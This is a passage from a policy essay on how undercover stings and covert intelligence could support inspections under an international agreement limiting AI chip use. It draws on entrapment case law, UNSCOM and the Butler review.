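| Main question | Was the defendant disposed to commit the crime before agents approached him? | Did the authorities do more than offer an ordinary opportunity? | Did the authorities incite the crime, and was the trial fair? |
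| Who decides | Usually a jury | The trial judge | The court, once national appeals have ended |
| Result if there was entrapment | Acquittal | The judge stops the prosecution | A ruling that the state breached the right to a fair trial |

### Two offers to a chip owner

Suppose that renting a large number of chips to an unlicensed Chinese company were a crime under all three systems. A former employee tells investigators that a chip owner is already doing this. With a senior officer's approval, an undercover agent contacts the owner, says she represents an unlicensed company in Shenzhen, and asks for 800 H200s for 90 days at two dollars per chip-hour. That is about 12.6 million TPP, just above the limit in the November rule. The owner agrees the same afternoon and suggests putting the contract in his cousin's name.

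This evidence would probably be usable in all three systems. He accepted promptly and thought of the disguise himself, which suggests he was already willing. The agent asked for the chips as a real customer might, and she had grounds for suspicion. The European court might still ask who supervised her, since it has tended to prefer supervision by a judge or prosecutor.

A second agent picks an owner nobody suspects. He refuses because the deal is illegal. She returns six times over four months, raises her offer from two dollars per chip-hour to ten, and tells him that her company will collapse without the chips. By the time he gives in, her offer for 90 days has risen from about $3.5 million to $17.3 million.

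An American jury would probably acquit him, because his refusals suggest that he wasn't disposed to commit the crime, and an English judge would probably stop the case. In a similar case, *Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had incited a prosecutor who turned down a bribe, then took it after repeated offers.

If the second owner had secretly offered chips to other banned companies before the agent called, an American jury could convict him despite the pressure, because he was already disposed to commit the crime. An English judge might still stop the case, since she would look mainly at how the agent behaved.

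Offering a high price or asking twice isn't improper in itself. Real smugglers may pay more than the market rate, and Lord Hutton pointed out in *Looseley* that drug dealers don't volunteer drugs to strangers, so a buyer may have to persist. If illicit customers were paying three dollars per chip-hour, an agent could probably offer three dollars and ask again if the seller hesitated. She should record where the figure came from.

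Courts are more lenient towards private testers than towards people who work for the state. 25 Bedford Row's *Private informant entrapment as a form of Abuse of Process*, an article from a set of London barristers, treats this distinction as central to the English cases. In *Regina v Hardwicke and Thwaites* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that a journalist's encouragement of a crime need not lead a court to exclude the evidence, because it would not damage public trust as similar police conduct would. American defendants also generally can't claim entrapment by a purely private person. If the police asked a journalist to make the offer, however, a court would probably treat her as their agent, as the court in *Sherman* treated the informer.

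### Can one state use covert evidence against another?

A government can accuse another without going to court, but it still has to persuade countries that may not trust it. Baker and colleagues count this as a drawback of national intelligence, which they describe as more adversarial than other kinds of verification and "harder for third parties to verify". Publishing an undercover recording may expose the agent who made it, but if the accuser publishes only its conclusion, the accused state can say that the accuser made it up.

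The United Nations faced this problem in Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took on the nuclear inspections. That year a defector described large machines for enriching uranium that Iraq hadn't declared. In June, inspectors used intelligence from member states to track the machines to a military site near Fallujah. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed trucks driving away with the machines. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in early July, so the inspectors no longer had to rely on the defector's account.

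UNSCOM depended on governments for staff as well as intelligence, and Iraq accused its inspectors of spying. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to intercept Iraqi military communications for its own purposes. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing and after months of Iraqi obstruction, so the spying wasn't the only reason they lost access. But it gave Iraq a strong argument against letting them back. UN weapons inspectors didn't return until November 2002, under a new body, UNMOVIC, which employed its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments.

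An AI inspectorate that ran its own stings would invite the same accusation. It would be safer to leave stings to national agencies and let the inspectorate receive tips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow this arrangement, because it supports independent verification by the United States and China alongside the agreement's technical body.

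Agents who run covert tests might have little protection. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START let each side use "national technical means" and forbade the other to interfere with them. That term usually refers to satellites and other remote sensors, so a country that caught a foreign agent posing as a chip buyer could still arrest her.

Intelligence agencies can also mislead their own governments. In 2004, after the invasion of Iraq had failed to turn up the expected weapons, a committee of British privy counsellors chaired by Lord Butler published its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The review found that one of the main sources for MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had passed on hearsay about some subjects, and that MI6 had withdrawn reports from another as unreliable. It also found that a foreign service's reports about biological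 weapons were seriously flawed, and that the government's 2002 public dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough.

The review was much more positive about the work against A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a secret trade in nuclear technology. British and American agencies had penetrated his network. In October 2003, officials acting on their intelligence searched a ship bound for Libya and found parts for uranium centrifuges. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December and admitted inspectors. Experts could examine the parts directly, which they could not do with a conversation that an Iraqi source claimed to have heard.

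Scher cites the Butler review as a guide to finding covert AI projects, but he expects AI research to be harder to detect than weapons programmes. Data centres and chips are the only inputs that leave much of a physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips.

States that say the evidence against them is forged are sometimes right. In March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were not authentic, after comparing their form, contents and signatures with those of genuine papers. If a government released a recording of a chip owner offering to serve a secret project, other governments would likewise need records to check it against, such as signed emails or bank transfers.

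### How could an open inspection confirm a covert lead?

Suppose an undercover agent posing as a broker learns that a warehouse holds 600 unregistered chips, enough to pass the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven weeks. Her government can give the inspectorate the address without sharing her recording. The inspectorate first looks for supporting evidence it can discuss openly, such as electricity use, satellite images and import records. It then asks to visit several sites at short notice, including the warehouse, so the host can't easily tell which one prompted the request.

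At the warehouse, the inspectors count and identify the chips as an auditor would. If they find chips that the host failed to register, they have established a breach without the agent's help. To show that the chips trained a model, they also need evidence such as job logs, partly trained models in storage, or a technician's account. They should copy the files in front of the host's representatives and leave them an identical set, so that neither side can later alter its copy unnoticed. Scher observes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search may turn up notes even if the machines are gone.

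Before the inspectors visit the warehouse, the agent's government could give the other members a hash of its intelligence file. If the government later had to release the file, the other members could confirm that it had described the warehouse before the visit.

The file may not stay secret if the case ends in a criminal trial. In *Edwards and Lewis v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights found the trials unfair because the judges who ruled on entrapment had seen prosecution evidence that the defence hadn't. A prosecutor who relies only on the chips and files found in the warehouse has a better chance of protecting the agent, though the defence may still ask what led the inspectors there.

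A lead could still be true even if inspectors found the warehouse empty. Suppose the inspectorate thought the lead was 50% likely to be true, and an inspection would find the chips 80% of the time if they were there. Finding none would lower the probability to about 17%. That might justify watching the site's electricity use for a few months, but it would hardly justify a public accusation.

The host might also refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that others could presume a violation if it did, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach. The other members could then respond to the refusal without revealing the agent or proving what was in the warehouse.
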